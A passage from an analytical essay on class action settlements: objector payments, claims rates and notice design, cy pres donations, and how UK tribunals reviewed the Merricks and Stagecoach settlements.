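Objecting isn't worth it for an ordinary class member, so most serious objections come from people with other motives, such as rival lawyers who want to save their own cases and a few nonprofit groups that object on principle.

Public Citizen began objecting to settlements well before the Center for Class Action Fairness did. Two of its lawyers, Wolfman and Morrison, opposed settlements over asbestos, breast implants and heart valves, and several that gave coupons to vehicle buyers and airline passengers. The Center later objected to a settlement with RadioShack, which customers had sued for printing card expiration dates on receipts. The customers' lawyers would have received $1 million and the class $830,000 in coupons. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the objection, according to Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Redman v. RadioShack Corp*.

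In its comments on the proposed 2018 rule, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2017) argued that only nonprofits can consistently pursue good objections, because a bad-faith objector is more likely to be paid to drop an objection than a good-faith objector is to win. The Institute has an interest in this argument because its own lawyers object to settlements, but the economics support it. In the John Hancock case, for example, the objector's lawyer earned a tiny fraction of what class counsel did.

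### Paying objectors to go away

Professional objectors have found that they can earn more by appealing when they lose before the trial judge, then accepting payment to drop the appeal. The parties usually can't distribute the money while an appeal is pending. In the bank case, class counsel are waiting for $3 million. If an appeal takes a year and money is worth 5 percent a year, the delay costs them $150,000, and answering the appeal might cost another $50,000. It would make sense for them to pay the objector up to $200,000 to drop the appeal, even if it were hopeless. The delay costs customers more, about $400,000 on their $8 million, but they take no part in the negotiation.

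In *The End of Objector Blackmail?* (2009), law professor Brian Fitzpatrick uses "objector blackmail" to describe class members taking private payments to drop their objections. He argues that these payments do harm whether or not the objection has merit. Paying to settle a worthless objection encourages more of them, and paying to settle a good one deprives the class of its benefit. In *Mullane*, the Supreme Court relied on the idea that one person's successful objection helps everyone in the same position. A secret payment removes that protection, because the objector gets the money and the settlement terms don't change.

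Weak objections also do uncompensated harm. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Thoughts on "professional objectors"*, they lead to rulings that other judges cite when dismissing good objections, and class counsel may raise their fees to cover the cost of buying objectors off. But professional objectors sometimes attack bad settlements and occasionally win, the article concedes, so a judge can't safely ignore an objection because of who filed it.

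The first rule, from 2003, required objectors to get the trial judge's permission to withdraw an objection but not to drop an appeal, so those who wanted payment waited for the appeal. In 2012 Fitzpatrick, Wolfman and Morrison asked the rules committee to ban payments for dropping appeals. The committee instead required a judge's approval for such payments, in Rule 23(e)(5)(B).

Under the 2018 rule, a benefit to the objector's lawyer or to anyone else counts as a payment, and the trial judge can approve or refuse it even while the case is on appeal, as the National Consumer Law Center explains. An objector who wants nothing in return can now withdraw without permission. But the rule has no standard for approving payments, and typically nobody opposes the request.

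Fitzpatrick looked for every request that judges had ruled on by April 2020. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Objector Blackmail Update*, lists six.

| Case | Class counsel's fee | Payment to objectors | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen timing chains | $8.5 million | Undisclosed | Approved | Avoided delay |
| Experian data breach | $10.5 million | $10,000 | Approved | Objection helped frame the issues |
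| Western Union | $425,000 | $79,740 | Refused | None in writing |
| Foreign exchange rates | $300.3 million | $300,000 | Refused | Would encourage similar appeals |
| Dental supplies | $26.7 million | $150,000 | Approved | Avoided delay; helped frame the issues |
| Takata airbags | $74.8 million | $1.9 million, to 12 objectors | Approved | Improved the claims process |

Avoiding delay is a poor reason to approve a payment, because the objector caused the delay. Fitzpatrick compares such a payment to paying a bank robber to return the money. The argument about framing the issues is nearly as weak, because it could justify nearly every payment. Fitzpatrick read the objections in both cases and found them no different from almost any others.

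The Takata payment is easier to defend because the objectors suggested a lottery to get more class members to take part in the settlement, and class counsel agreed to spend $5 million on it. But Fitzpatrick points out that people who improve a settlement can ask the judge for a fee in the ordinary way, without holding up everyone's money on appeal.

The rule may still have made the practice less profitable. In the three approved cases with disclosed amounts, the payments mostly reflected the hours the objectors' lawyers had worked, not how much class counsel stood to lose from delay. Payments set that way should discourage people hoping for a large payoff, though six cases are too few to be very confident.

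Fitzpatrick also tried to measure whether objectors were appealing less. Using software that reads court dockets, he found 107 appeals among 2,809 settled class cases that ended in 2018, and 120 among 2,691 in 2019, the first full year of the rule. The rate rose from 3.8 to 4.5 percent. He admits the method is crude, since the software counted every kind of appeal and included cases that settled before certification. His earlier research had found only 27 appeals by objectors in a year. If objectors filed about that many in 2018 and the new rule cut the number by a third, there would be nine fewer appeals, and ordinary variation in the other 80 could easily hide the change. The count therefore gives no sign that the rule worked, though it doesn't show that the rule failed.

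Courts have also dealt with payments to objectors after the fact. In *Pearson v. Target* (2020), Judge Hamilton called objector blackmail a recurring problem, and the Seventh Circuit made objectors give up payments they had received before the 2018 rule took effect. Fitzpatrick suggests that the parties could solve the problem themselves by writing settlements that become void if anyone pays an objector, though he had never seen anyone try it. This might work, but class counsel would have to risk the entire settlement to make the threat credible.

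### Asking people directly

Opt-outs and objections show only what people do when responding is more trouble than it's worth. A survey can ask people who would never write to a court, but the closest large study covers multidistrict litigation rather than class actions. In multidistrict litigation, federal judges gather thousands of similar individual lawsuits, often over a drug or medical device, before one judge. Each plaintiff has hired a lawyer and sued in their own name, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether a settlement is fair to them.

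Burch and Williams (2022) surveyed 217 plaintiffs from 42 states online for *Perceptions of Justice in Multidistrict Litigation*. Of those who responded, 64 percent were dissatisfied with their lawyer, 67 percent didn't understand what was happening in their case, and 1.8 percent, or about four people, felt the lawsuit had achieved what they hoped. Nearly 60 percent would have waited longer for a chance to tell their story, some for up to five more years, even though 73 percent already considered the delay unreasonable.

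*MDL for the People* (Burch 2023), a second article from the same survey, reports that fewer than half of the plaintiffs could name their lawyer, 69 percent did not know who their judge was, and only three had ever attended a hearing. Most of the plaintiffs had suffered serious injuries, and over half had lawyers or firms with leading roles in the litigation.

The study's main weakness is its sample. Burch and Williams recruited people through social media, news coverage and plaintiffs' lawyers, and nobody has a list of all such plaintiffs to compare them with. Roger Michalski, who admired the study, warned in a 2021 review for Jotwell that readers should treat any claim about representativeness with "lavish caution". The study drew a published reply, *Anecdotes Versus Data in the Search for Truth About Multidistrict Litigation*. Angry people are more likely to fill in a survey about their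 lawyer, so the true rate of dissatisfaction may well be lower than 64 percent. The answers about knowledge are probably more reliable, because people who care enough to respond should know more about their cases than those who don't.

Burch's survey participants are hard to compare with absent class members. She says they were not "the absentees of small-claims consumer class actions". If badly injured people with their own lawyers can't name the judge, a bank customer with $40 at stake almost certainly can't either. But the customer may not mind, because people probably care much less about being heard over a wrongful fee than over a ruined hip, though the survey can't show how much less.

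An older study was better designed to separate the effects of money and process. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1990) interviewed people in personal injury cases in three state courts. The cases had ended in a trial, arbitration, a settlement conference with a judge or a private settlement between the two sides. Litigants considered trials and arbitration fairer than private settlement, apparently because they felt their case got more respect in a hearing. They were less happy with the results of settlement conferences than with private settlements, because the conference results more often fell below their expectations.

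Litigants' satisfaction in that study was related to the process and their expectations, and had little to do with the objective outcome, the cost or the delay. *The Perception of Justice* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1989), an earlier report on the project, concluded that courts would do more to satisfy litigants by changing the tone of proceedings than by making them cheaper or faster. The survey by Burch and Williams fits this in part, since so many plaintiffs would have accepted more delay in return for being heard. But those plaintiffs also knew how little they had recovered, and because most had both a poor result and a poor experience, the survey can't show which upset them more.

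If class members judge a settlement by what they expected, their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether it pays enough. A customer who had forgotten about the $40 fee might be pleased by an unexpected check for $8, even if a better lawyer would have won $25. The notice, which the parties write, also shapes expectations. In *Pella*, four class representatives complained that the notice implied a guaranteed payment when the amounts were maximums. A notice that promised little would be more honest, but it might leave people content with a bad deal.

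These studies all questioned people who had their own cases, not absent class members. Shestowsky writes in *Civil Litigants' Evaluations of Their Legal Experiences* that research on litigants' experiences is thin in general. Surveying a class would be fairly cheap. A random sample of 1,000 customers gives results within about 3 percentage points, whether the class has fifty thousand members or fifty million. Paying each person sampled $20 to read a neutral summary and answer questions would cost $20,000, compared with $1 million for notice and administration in the bank example.

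The judge would have to choose the survey questions carefully. Customers can't estimate the chance of winning at trial, but they know better than anyone whether they would fill in a 12-page form or use a discount code. In the first *Times* settlement, a survey could have asked subscribers whether they wanted a free-month code before Judge Abrams counted the codes at face value.

In *The Undemocratic Class Action*, Almendares (2023) is skeptical of efforts to make class actions more democratic or to find a substitute for democracy. Almendares argues that judges should examine fees and settlement terms closely, so that lawyers do well only if the class does. This is sensible, particularly where each person has little at stake and no wish to be consulted. Treating survey answers as votes would repeat the error of counting silence as consent, because most respondents would never have thought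 about the claim. But a survey about codes and claim forms would help judges do the examination Almendares wants, since they can't tie the lawyers' pay to what the class receives without knowing whether class members will use it.

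## How much money reaches class members

Suppose a company offers $50 to each of a million customers who files a claim, and 4 percent of them file.

- Headline value: 1,000,000 × $50 = $50 million
- Paid to class members: 40,000 × $50 = $2 million
- Lawyers' fee at 25 percent of the headline: $12.5 million
- Lawyers' share of everything the company pays: $12.5 million ÷ $14.5 million = 86 percent

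A judge can accurately call this fee 25 percent of the settlement's stated value, but it would be 25 percent of the total paid to lawyers and class members only if three-quarters of the class filed claims. In *Drazen* and the California Pizza Kitchen case, fewer than 2 percent of class members did so.

Real settlements can be almost as lopsided. *Class Action Settlements Serve Lawyers Over Class Members* (2021), a press release from the American Tort Reform Association, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits, reports that in a 2020 case over the sleep tracking on Fitbit watches, class counsel received $7,065,940 in fees and costs and the class received $1,768,625. Counsel received 80 percent of the total.

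### Claims rates in ordinary settlements

Outsiders rarely learn how many class members file claims. *Do Class Actions Benefit Class Members?*, a 2013 study by Mayer Brown, a law firm that defends companies, reports that contracts routinely forbid settlement administrators to disclose the number. The study cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found payment data for fewer than one in five of the class actions it examined.

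The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, ordered seven of the largest settlement administrators to each hand over records of its ten largest consumer settlements, by number of notices sent, for each year from 2013 to 2015. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) covers the 149 settlements with usable data, 124 of which required at least some class members to file a claim.

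The median claims rate was 9 percent. Weighted by the number of people notified, the average was 4 percent, because the largest settlements tended to have lower rates. The weighted average is more useful for an absent class member because it is roughly the chance that a person who gets a notice will file a claim. Rates were 2 percent or less in a tenth of the settlements and 34 percent or more in another tenth.

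| How class members heard | Median claims rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Mailed packet | 16% | 10% |
| Postcard with a detachable claim form | 12% | 10% |
| Postcard without one | 5% | 5% |
| Email | 2% | 3% |
| One attempt to reach people | 8% | 4% |
| Two or more attempts | 17% | 9% |

These differences don't prove that packets and reminders cause more people to claim, because a company that mails packets may have better records or closer relations with its customers. Also, only 15 settlements used more than one round of notice. After adjusting for the other features it could measure, the FTC still found claims rates 7.3 percentage points lower with email than with packets, and 5.7 points higher with a second attempt at notice. Email and postcards, which are cheaper than packets, made up 92 percent of notices sent.

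The FTC's method could also overstate the claims rate, because it divided claims by the number of people sent a notice, and some people claim after seeing an advertisement instead. The rate exceeded 100 percent in eight settlements, reaching 3,263 percent in one, and the FTC left those eight out.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending and banking, had already found a similar figure in its *Arbitration Study* (2015). The median claims rate was 8 percent in the 105 financial settlements for which court records gave the data. According to JD Supra, about 32 million people a year were eligible for relief, and the settlements totaled $2.7 billion, including non-cash relief and lawyers' fees. Over the study's five years, that is about $17 per eligible person before subtracting the fees and unclaimed money.

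Reported claims rates are higher in securities class actions. Cornerstone Research's *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions* (2026) covers 353 settlements from 2015 to 2024 and finds a median rate of 44.1 percent. But Cornerstone measures approved losses as a share of estimated damages, so one pension fund can count for as much as thousands of small shareholders. The damages estimates may also be too high, which would lower the rate. The 91.3 percent rate in *Bartz* is a share of books, so these rates are not directly comparable.

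### Studies by defense lawyers

Much of the other payment data comes from firms that defend companies against class actions. Mayer Brown acknowledges in *New Study Finds That Class Members Rarely Benefit From Class Actions* (2013) that it did its study at the request of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform. The Institute later commissioned a paper from a lawyer at the firm, Pincus (2020), who argues that class actions usually neither compensate people nor deter wrongdoing.

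A Mayer Brown study covered 148 consumer and employee cases filed in 2009, chosen from two trade publications rather than at random. Forty had ended in class settlements by September 2013, and 18 of those were claims-made. The study found payment data for only six of the 18. Five had claims rates of 12 percent or less, and the lowest was 0.000006 percent, or one person in nearly 17 million. The sixth, over retirement money lost in Bernie Madoff's fraud, had a rate of 98.72 percent. Its 470 class members stood to receive an average of more than $2.5 million each.

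Six cases can't support a general estimate. The study's appendix adds more than twenty others, but the lawyers chose them because the payouts were small. In one, over Ford Explorers, 75 people out of a million took part. The study also emphasizes that most of the 148 cases produced nothing for class members, but judges dismissed many of those suits as meritless, so the class members in them didn't lose anything through a settlement.

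The law firm Jones Day studied a larger sample, 110 consumer fraud settlements that federal judges approved from 2010 to 2018. In claims-made deals, class members received on average 23 percent of the money (*An Empirical Analysis of Federal Consumer Fraud Class Action Settlements (2010–2018)*, 2020). The firm named no outside sponsor in its summary, but the Colorado director of a business group credited the work to the American Tort Reform Association when he sent it to state legislators (Gagliardi, in *Sb 20-080, Consumer Protection Act Damages*).

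Legal Newsline's *A look at consumer class actions* (2020) covers 110 cases, fewer than 50 of which had enough public data to calculate a claims rate. The average rate was 6.99 percent, or 4.36 percent without four unusually high cases. The median attorney fee was $966,250 and the median payment to the class was $842,500. The two medians may come from different settlements, so they don't support Legal Newsline's inference that lawyers received more than their clients in half the cases.

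The claims rates that defense firms report are not far from the government's, despite the firms' sponsors and clients. The firms' interests show more in which cases they emphasize. The lawyers' share also depends heavily on what a study counts. Fitzpatrick's 15 percent for fees and expenses was a share of what defendants agreed to pay, whereas a RAND study of insurance cases, which Mayer Brown cites, counted what class members actually claimed and put the lawyers' average share at 47 percent.

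The 2018 rule was supposed to make judges look at how well the money reaches people. Jones Day's *An Empirical Analysis of Federal Consumer Fraud Class Action Settlements (2019–2020)* (2021) examined 31 settlements approved in 2019 and 2020 and found that some judges still approved settlements without data on participation. Class members got under 30 percent of the money in claims-made settlements, but the samples are too small to tell whether that is an improvement on 23 percent.

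### What people make of a notice

In January 2018, the FTC tested how people read emailed notices in an experiment with 8,000 members of an online panel. Each saw a picture of an inbox with ten emails, one of them about a $100 refund from an invented company called Sonoro Technologies. The researchers randomly varied that email's sender, subject line and text, and asked people which emails they would open and what they thought the Sonoro email was about.

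| Subject line | Would open | Understood what it was |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of Refund | 53% | 40% |
| Notice of Refund, with "$100 Available" | 42% | 28% |
| Notice of Class Action Settlement | 39% | 45% |
| Same, with the $100 refund | 39% | 34% |
| *Lavin v. Sonoro Technologies* Class Action Settlement | 27% | 48% |
| Same, with the $100 refund | 26% | 35% |

Mentioning the $100 in the subject line made people more suspicious. With it, 52 percent took the email for an advertisement, compared with 40 percent without it, and more people used words like "scam" and "spam" to explain why they wouldn't open the email. Legal wording helped people recognize what the email was but made them less willing to open it.

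The text of the message involved a similar trade-off. Of the people who read a long, formal notice, 57 percent recognized what it was, compared with 44 percent for the shortest version. But 30 percent of those who read the long notice thought the refund would arrive automatically, compared with 22 percent for the shortest.

The panel was not a random sample of the public, and people overstate what they would do. In the experiment, 38 percent said they would open the Sonoro email, while in ten real campaigns only 14 percent of recipients opened theirs. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages.

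A rough calculation suggests where class members drop out before claiming. If 14 percent open the email, 49 percent of those understand what it is, and 41 percent of those know what to do next, 2.8 percent are left. That is close to the 3 percent who claim in settlements announced by email, though the match is partly luck because the figures come from different groups of people. Still, the calculation shows that a claims rate this low doesn't require anyone to have read the offer and turned it down.

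In the FTC's records of real settlements, notices that prominently used plain words such as "refund" or "cash" had claims rates about 10 percentage points higher, after adjustment. Only 40 percent of the notices the FTC reviewed used such words, although 94 percent of the settlements they described paid cash. The link between wording and claims rates is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment. The two results don't really conflict, because the experiment tested dollar amounts in a subject line, where they resemble junk mail.

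### Paying without a claim form

A company that knows who its customers are can avoid the notice problem by sending them the money directly. The law firm Orrick (2022) describes a settlement over overdraft fees in which a bank agreed to pay $4.25 million and to stop trying to collect another $1.5 million from customers. The bank's records identify who is owed money, a formula sets each share, and customers don't have to file anything.

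Brian Fitzpatrick and Robert Gilbert studied fifteen small consumer class actions against large banks. Two required claim forms, and the FTC gives their compensation rates as 1.76 and 7.39 percent. Fitzpatrick and Gilbert concluded that small consumer cases can compensate people meaningfully when banks pay automatically, especially by direct deposit or with standard-sized checks instead of cheaper postcard-sized ones. They don't claim that these cases are typical.

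Many class members never cash the checks they are mailed. In the FTC's data, people cashed an average of 55 percent of checks in settlements that paid them directly and 77 percent in settlements that required them to file a claim first. At those rates, people would collect $27.5 million from a million $50 checks in direct-payment settlements and $38.5 million from the same number of checks in claims settlements.

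| Method | Share of the class paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Email notice, claim form, check | 3% × 77% = 2.3% | $1.2 million |
| Mailed packet, claim form, check | 10% × 77% = 7.7% | $3.9 million |
| Check mailed to everyone | 55% | $27.5 million |
| Credit to everyone's account | Nearly 100% | Nearly $50 million |

The table overstates the gain, because a company that expects to pay everyone will offer each person less. If the company in the opening example put its whole $14.5 million cost into a common fund with a 25 percent fee, $10.9 million would remain, or $10.88 for each customer. People cash about 52 percent of direct-payment checks of that size, so roughly $5.7 million would reach them before mailing costs. That is nearly three times the original $2 million, at no extra cost to the company. But the fee would fall from $12.5 million to $3.6 million, which helps explain why class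 counsel might prefer the claims-made version.

About $5.2 million in checks would go uncashed. If the company got that money back, it would benefit from sending flimsy checks to old addresses. Neither side gains by making the money hard to get if it goes into a second payment to class members who cashed their first checks.

Automatic payment isn't always possible. Mayer Brown points out that companies often lack purchase records, and a food manufacturer usually doesn't know who bought a mislabeled jar in a supermarket. Of the 13 settlements in its sample that paid automatically, ten involved retirement plans, which have records of their members. When a claim form is needed, there is better evidence that reminders and detachable forms raise claims rates than that short forms do. The FTC found no significant link between a form's length and the claims rate, but that analysis covered only 51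 settlements and could easily have missed one. Forms that required original receipts or a notary had claims rates 27 percentage points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance, but only 5 percent of settlements used them.

### Claims from bots

Easy online forms also attract people who were never in the class. Digital Disbursements, a settlement payment company, reported receiving more than 80 million claims with strong signs of fraud in 2023, up from fewer than half a million in 2021, according to Jones Day's *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted to Class Action Settlement Funds Heighten Settlement Risk*. Jones Day's *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted to Class Action Settlement Funds* (2024) adds that fraudsters appear to use bots abroad and that in several cases claims far exceeded the estimated class size.

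The figures come from a single payment company and describe suspicious claims, including any that the company caught. But even a small share getting through can reduce payments to genuine claimants. If 40,000 genuine claimants are sharing a $2 million fund, 40,000 fake claims that pass the checks would cut each genuine claimant's payment from $50 to $25. The claims rate would also double from 4 to 8 percent, so a judge who looked only at the rate would think the settlement was working better. The FTC's data, from settlements of 2013 to 2015, predate this problem.

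Jones Day advises defendants to cap the total they pay and to use administrators with proper fraud controls. A cap protects the company, but genuine claimants then have to share a fixed sum with bots that file fake claims. Requiring receipts would stop some of the fraud, but it would also exclude many honest people who threw theirs away. Automatic payment avoids this tradeoff because the company sends money only to customers in its own records, so a bot can't claim it.

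### Money that goes to charity

When class members don't collect, or the parties never intend them to, the money sometimes goes to a charity under the doctrine of cy pres. The usual justification is that paying everyone would cost more than it is worth. In a case over Facebook's Beacon program, which told users' friends what the users had bought online, the $9.5 million settlement put about $6.5 million into a new organization to fund internet privacy projects. Class counsel received more than $2.3 million and, apart from payments to the named plaintiffs, users received nothing. Divided among, say, four million users, $6.5 million would have come to about $1.60 each.

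The Ninth Circuit upheld the deal in *Lane v. Facebook*. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting, pointed out that users also had no protection against Facebook doing the same thing again. Facebook had ended Beacon months earlier and could restart it under another name. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2013. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the objectors had attacked the details of this one settlement, so broader questions about when courts should allow such payments would have to wait for another case.

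Some judges have been stricter about who receives the money. An appeals court threw out a settlement with AOL, over advertisements in subscribers' emails, because the charities chosen to receive money had nothing to do with the claims. Judge Lee Rosenthal, in Texas, approved a donation in a data breach case because she felt bound by earlier decisions, but she warned that such cy pres donations depart from the purpose of compensating people who were harmed.

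Cy pres can also make a fee look smaller than it is. Suppose the $5.2 million in uncashed checks went to charity. The lawyers' $3.6 million would still be 25 percent of the fund, but 39 percent of the money that went to lawyers and class members. In 15 settlements with cy pres payments that Jones Day examined, charities got an average of $1.55 million, class members $900,000 and lawyers $2.2 million.

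Donating settlement money is reasonable when a second round of checks would cost more than it would deliver to class members. A donation is much harder to defend when the parties have made no attempt to pay class members, or when the judge counts it at full value in setting class counsel's fee. Basing the fee only on the money that reaches class members would give class counsel a reason to look for them before turning to a donation.

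### What a low claims rate means

A 4 percent claims rate could mean that the notice failed, that the money was too little to bother with, or that class members didn't feel wronged. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* favors the first explanation. It argues that people evidently want the money, because they cash most of the checks they get, so paperwork must be what stops them. The FTC's data give this some support, because the claims rate was 6 percent where the typical payment was under $10 and only 7 percent where it was over $200. If people had weighed the payment against the effort, many more should have responded to $200. But many people probably didn't know how much they could get, since about a third of the notices gave no estimate of the payment and many people probably never read theirs.

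Once people have a check, they are more likely to cash it if it is larger. In direct-payment settlements, they cashed 39 percent of checks under $10 and about 80 percent of those between $50 and $200. Most people don't bother to deposit a check for a few dollars, so even a perfect notice would not get them to file a form for the same amount.

Some class members may also have no complaint. Legal Newsline describes a suit over a "No Added Sugar" label in which the class representative said she had always understood what the words meant. A witness before the House Financial Services Committee (2016) similarly criticized the CFPB study for not testing whether the people who got money had valid claims. A claims process can fail by paying the wrong people as well as by paying too few. Still, class members' indifference doesn't prove that nobody was misled, and a judge can't tell from the claims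 rate alone which explanation is right.

Administrators could cheaply test whether a poor notice is keeping claims low. They could send plain-language reminders to a random 10,000 people who hadn't claimed and compare their response with that of another 10,000 who got no reminder. If the reminders doubled claims, the first notice was inadequate, and the judge could order reminders for everyone before the deadline.

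The argument that class actions deter wrongdoing even when few people collect is weak for claims-made settlements, because the company pays less when fewer people file claims. If the company in the opening example had wrongly taken $50 from each customer, it would have kept $35.5 million of the $50 million it took.

The deterrence argument also relies on class counsel to choose which companies to sue. A contributor to Judicature's *The Conservative Case for Class Actions* objects that the public can't trust an enforcer who profits personally from those decisions. That criticism is fair, but without class counsel there would often be no enforcement by customers at all, since the CFPB found that very few consumers bring their own claims against companies in arbitration or federal court.

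## How other countries protect people who are not in the room

At an American fairness hearing, the judge usually hears from two sides that both want the settlement approved. Judges in several Commonwealth countries call this the "adversarial void", and some legal systems have tried to address it by allowing someone to argue against the settlement or paying someone to do so.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court for competition law, has heard collective claims since October 2015. If a claim covers everybody who does not opt out, the tribunal must find that a settlement is "just and reasonable" before it takes effect. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Non-Confidential Judgment (CSAO Application)* (2025) explains that settlements of opt-in claims need no approval, because the representative can ask the members what they want. The tribunal considers much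 the same things as an American judge, such as the sum, the chance of winning more and the cost of continuing the case. But its rules are more relaxed about reversion, which they do not treat as unreasonable in itself.

### A funder who opposed the deal

In 2016 Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard on behalf of nearly everyone who had been an adult in the UK between 1992 and 2008, about 44 million people. The European Commission had found that Mastercard's fees on card payments between European countries broke competition law. Merricks argued that shops had passed the fees on to customers through higher prices, and estimated the loss at £14 billion, or roughly £300 a person.

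About 95 percent of the purchases by value were domestic, so the cross-border fees did not apply to them directly. Merricks had to prove that those fees had raised domestic fees, that banks had passed the increase on to shops, and that shops had passed it on to customers. After several defeats on these and other points, he settled in December 2024 for £200 million, 1.4 percent of the original claim.

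Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder (a company that pays for a lawsuit in return for a profit if it succeeds), had spent more than £41 million on the case and thought the settlement was far too low. It threatened to take Merricks to arbitration if he accepted. At his request, Mastercard agreed to cover up to £10 million of what the arbitration might cost him. A defendant's promise of money to the class's representative would normally be alarming, but this one was written into the settlement, and Merricks could use the money only for the arbitration. He might not have dared to settle without it.

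Innsworth then opposed the settlement at a three-day tribunal hearing. It was unusually well informed because it had seen Merricks's confidential legal advice. The tribunal still approved the £200 million settlement, finding that the chance of winning significantly more was low. The notice to 44 million class members led only one person to contact the tribunal, and that person made no submissions.

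A later ruling supports the tribunal's view of the settlement amount. Monckton Chambers' *Merricks' Collective Settlement Proceedings* (2026) reports that in 2026 the tribunal decided related cases brought by shops and found no proof that most of the shops had passed the fees on to customers. Merricks's own barrister wrote the note and has reason to defend the deal, but the ruling is a rare outside check on the value of a settled claim.

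Innsworth's opposition was much less useful on how to divide the money. It wanted the tribunal to offer every class member an equal share, which sounds generous to the class.

- £200 million ÷ 44 million people = about £4.50 each

Innsworth asked to be paid up to £179 million from whatever was left after class members made their claims, and hardly anyone would claim £4.50. One of its alternative proposals set aside the £179 million first, which would have left 48p for each class member. The tribunal divided the money differently.

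| Part of the settlement | Use |
|---|---|
| £100 million | Class members who claim: about £45 each if 5 percent do, and never more than £70 |
| About £45.5 million | Repaying Innsworth's costs |
| About £54.5 million | Minor costs, then about £22.5 million profit for Innsworth, then extra money for the class if more than 5 percent claim, and the rest to a legal charity |

The £45 payments are possible only because the tribunal expects about 42 million people not to claim. Those people will get nothing, and those who don't opt out will also lose their right to sue. That seems better than offering everyone a sum too small to be worth claiming, but payment then depends more on noticing an advertisement than on having suffered a loss.

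Innsworth challenged the division, and in *Innsworth Capital v Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2026) the High Court considered an arithmetical slip. The tribunal had based Innsworth's return partly on an Australian funder's average "return on investment" of 1.2. It thought this meant the total payout divided by the money spent, so it chose 1.5 and gave Innsworth £68 million. In the Australian evidence, the figure meant profit alone divided by the money spent. On that definition, 1.5 would have given Innsworth a £68 million profit on top of its costs, or about £114 million in all.

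The High Court upheld the award anyway, because the main reason for the award was the poor result for the class. That decision is defensible, though the market evidence the tribunal cited would have supported more than twice the profit. Class members had little at stake. If 5 percent of them claim, a bigger profit for Innsworth would have come out of the roughly £30 million that remains in the last part of the settlement and goes to the charity.

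The dispute also caused delay. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order (Varying CSAO and Payments)* (2026) released £62.56 million plus interest to the funder, Innsworth, on July 31, and Innsworth dropped its arbitration, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Row over British Mastercard claim settled* (2026). Class members still could not file claims. Resolver's *Mastercard update*, published after the order, gave the first half of 2027 as the expected time for paying them, more than two years after the settlement.

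### What rail passengers collected

Justin Gutmann sued train companies on behalf of passengers who held travelcards. These passengers could buy "boundary fares", which cover only the part of a journey outside the card's zones. Gutmann alleged that the companies had not made these fares easy enough to buy, so people paid twice for the part inside the zones. Stagecoach South Western Trains agreed in 2024 to pay up to £25 million to those who claimed. The tribunal had doubts about the first version of the deal at a hearing on April 29. The parties revised it the next day, and the tribunal approved it on May 10.

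About 1.4 million passengers may have been eligible, according to Legal Futures' *CAT approves £3.8m payment to charity from unclaimed damages*. Gutmann's side had hoped that 10 to 20 percent would claim. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (Stakeholder Entitlement)* (2025) records 7,290 valid claims worth about £217,000, or about £30 each. The number of claims was about half a percent of the number of passengers, and their value was less than 1 percent of the sum on offer.

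| Where Stagecoach's money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Passengers | £0.22 million |
| Charity | £3.78 million |
| Lawyers, funder and insurers | £10.95 million |
| Notifying and paying passengers | £0.75 million |

Passengers got 1.4 percent of the £15.7 million that Stagecoach paid, and the company kept £14.8 million of the £25 million it had offered. Before the hearing, the lawyers, funder and insurers agreed to the payment to charity, which was not in the settlement, but the funder and insurers wanted at least half of it to come from money that would otherwise go back to Stagecoach. The tribunal refused to change the settlement to make Stagecoach pay more, so the whole payment came out of the money available for the lawyers', funder's and insurers' costs and fees.

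The terms gave the lawyers and the funder an incentive to keep claims low. They could ask for up to £10.2 million of unclaimed damages, so each pound that passengers claimed below that level was a pound less for them. Legal Futures' *Train case lawyers will be paid more if fewer people claim damages* pointed this out when the tribunal approved the deal. There is no sign that anyone acted on the incentive. Gutmann's team relaunched the website, dropped a demand for proof of residence and advertised on the London Underground, and the tribunal found that nobody had behaved improperly.

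The tribunal had doubted from the start that even 10 percent would claim. It approved the deal because a trial was close and refusing would have meant giving up Stagecoach's money for a doubtful case. Those doubts proved justified when Gutmann lost the first trial against the remaining train companies in October 2025. The passengers probably did better than they would have in court, but almost all the benefit went to other people.

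### What the tribunal changed

After Gutmann's case, the tribunal said that parties must do far more work on likely claims before it approves a settlement. It applied this requirement in a case about a shipping cartel that had raised the price of delivering new cars. Before the January 2026 hearing on a £54 million settlement with two groups of shipping companies, it ordered the class's representative to produce research on how many people would claim. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CSAO Application) (MOL/NYKK)* (2026) describes the resulting survey.

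The researchers estimated that 11.5 percent of consumers would claim £45 and 11.2 percent would claim £100. Because people in surveys often say they have heard of things when they have not, the researchers also asked about a lawsuit that did not exist. When they disregarded the answers of people who said they knew of it, the estimate fell to 1.2 percent at both amounts. The lower figure is deliberately cautious, since somebody could have heard of the real case and been mistaken about the invented one. It still suggests that raising the payment above £45 would do little to increase claims unless more people knew about the case.

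American judges could order research of this kind, and a survey with a trick question costs little compared with a failed distribution. But the British case also shows the limits of such research. On the morning of the hearing, the tribunal still had no useful estimate, so it wrote again and received a range too wide to help. Only 1,390 possible claimants had registered on the website, and no class member asked to be heard.

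The tribunal has made other changes since *Merricks*. Parties must now set out the arguments against their own settlement, as a lawyer must when asking for an urgent court order without the other side present. The representative's barrister should normally write an opinion on why the deal is reasonable, which the tribunal sees and the defendant does not. This lets the barrister admit the case's weaknesses without damaging it if the judge rejects the settlement. However, the people presenting the arguments against the deal still want it approved, so they are not a substitute for an opponent.

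The most promising change came in the car case, where the tribunal said it would consider how much class members actually claim when it decides what the lawyers and funders get. It also encouraged settlements that return no unclaimed damages to the defendant.

### Australia's contradictors

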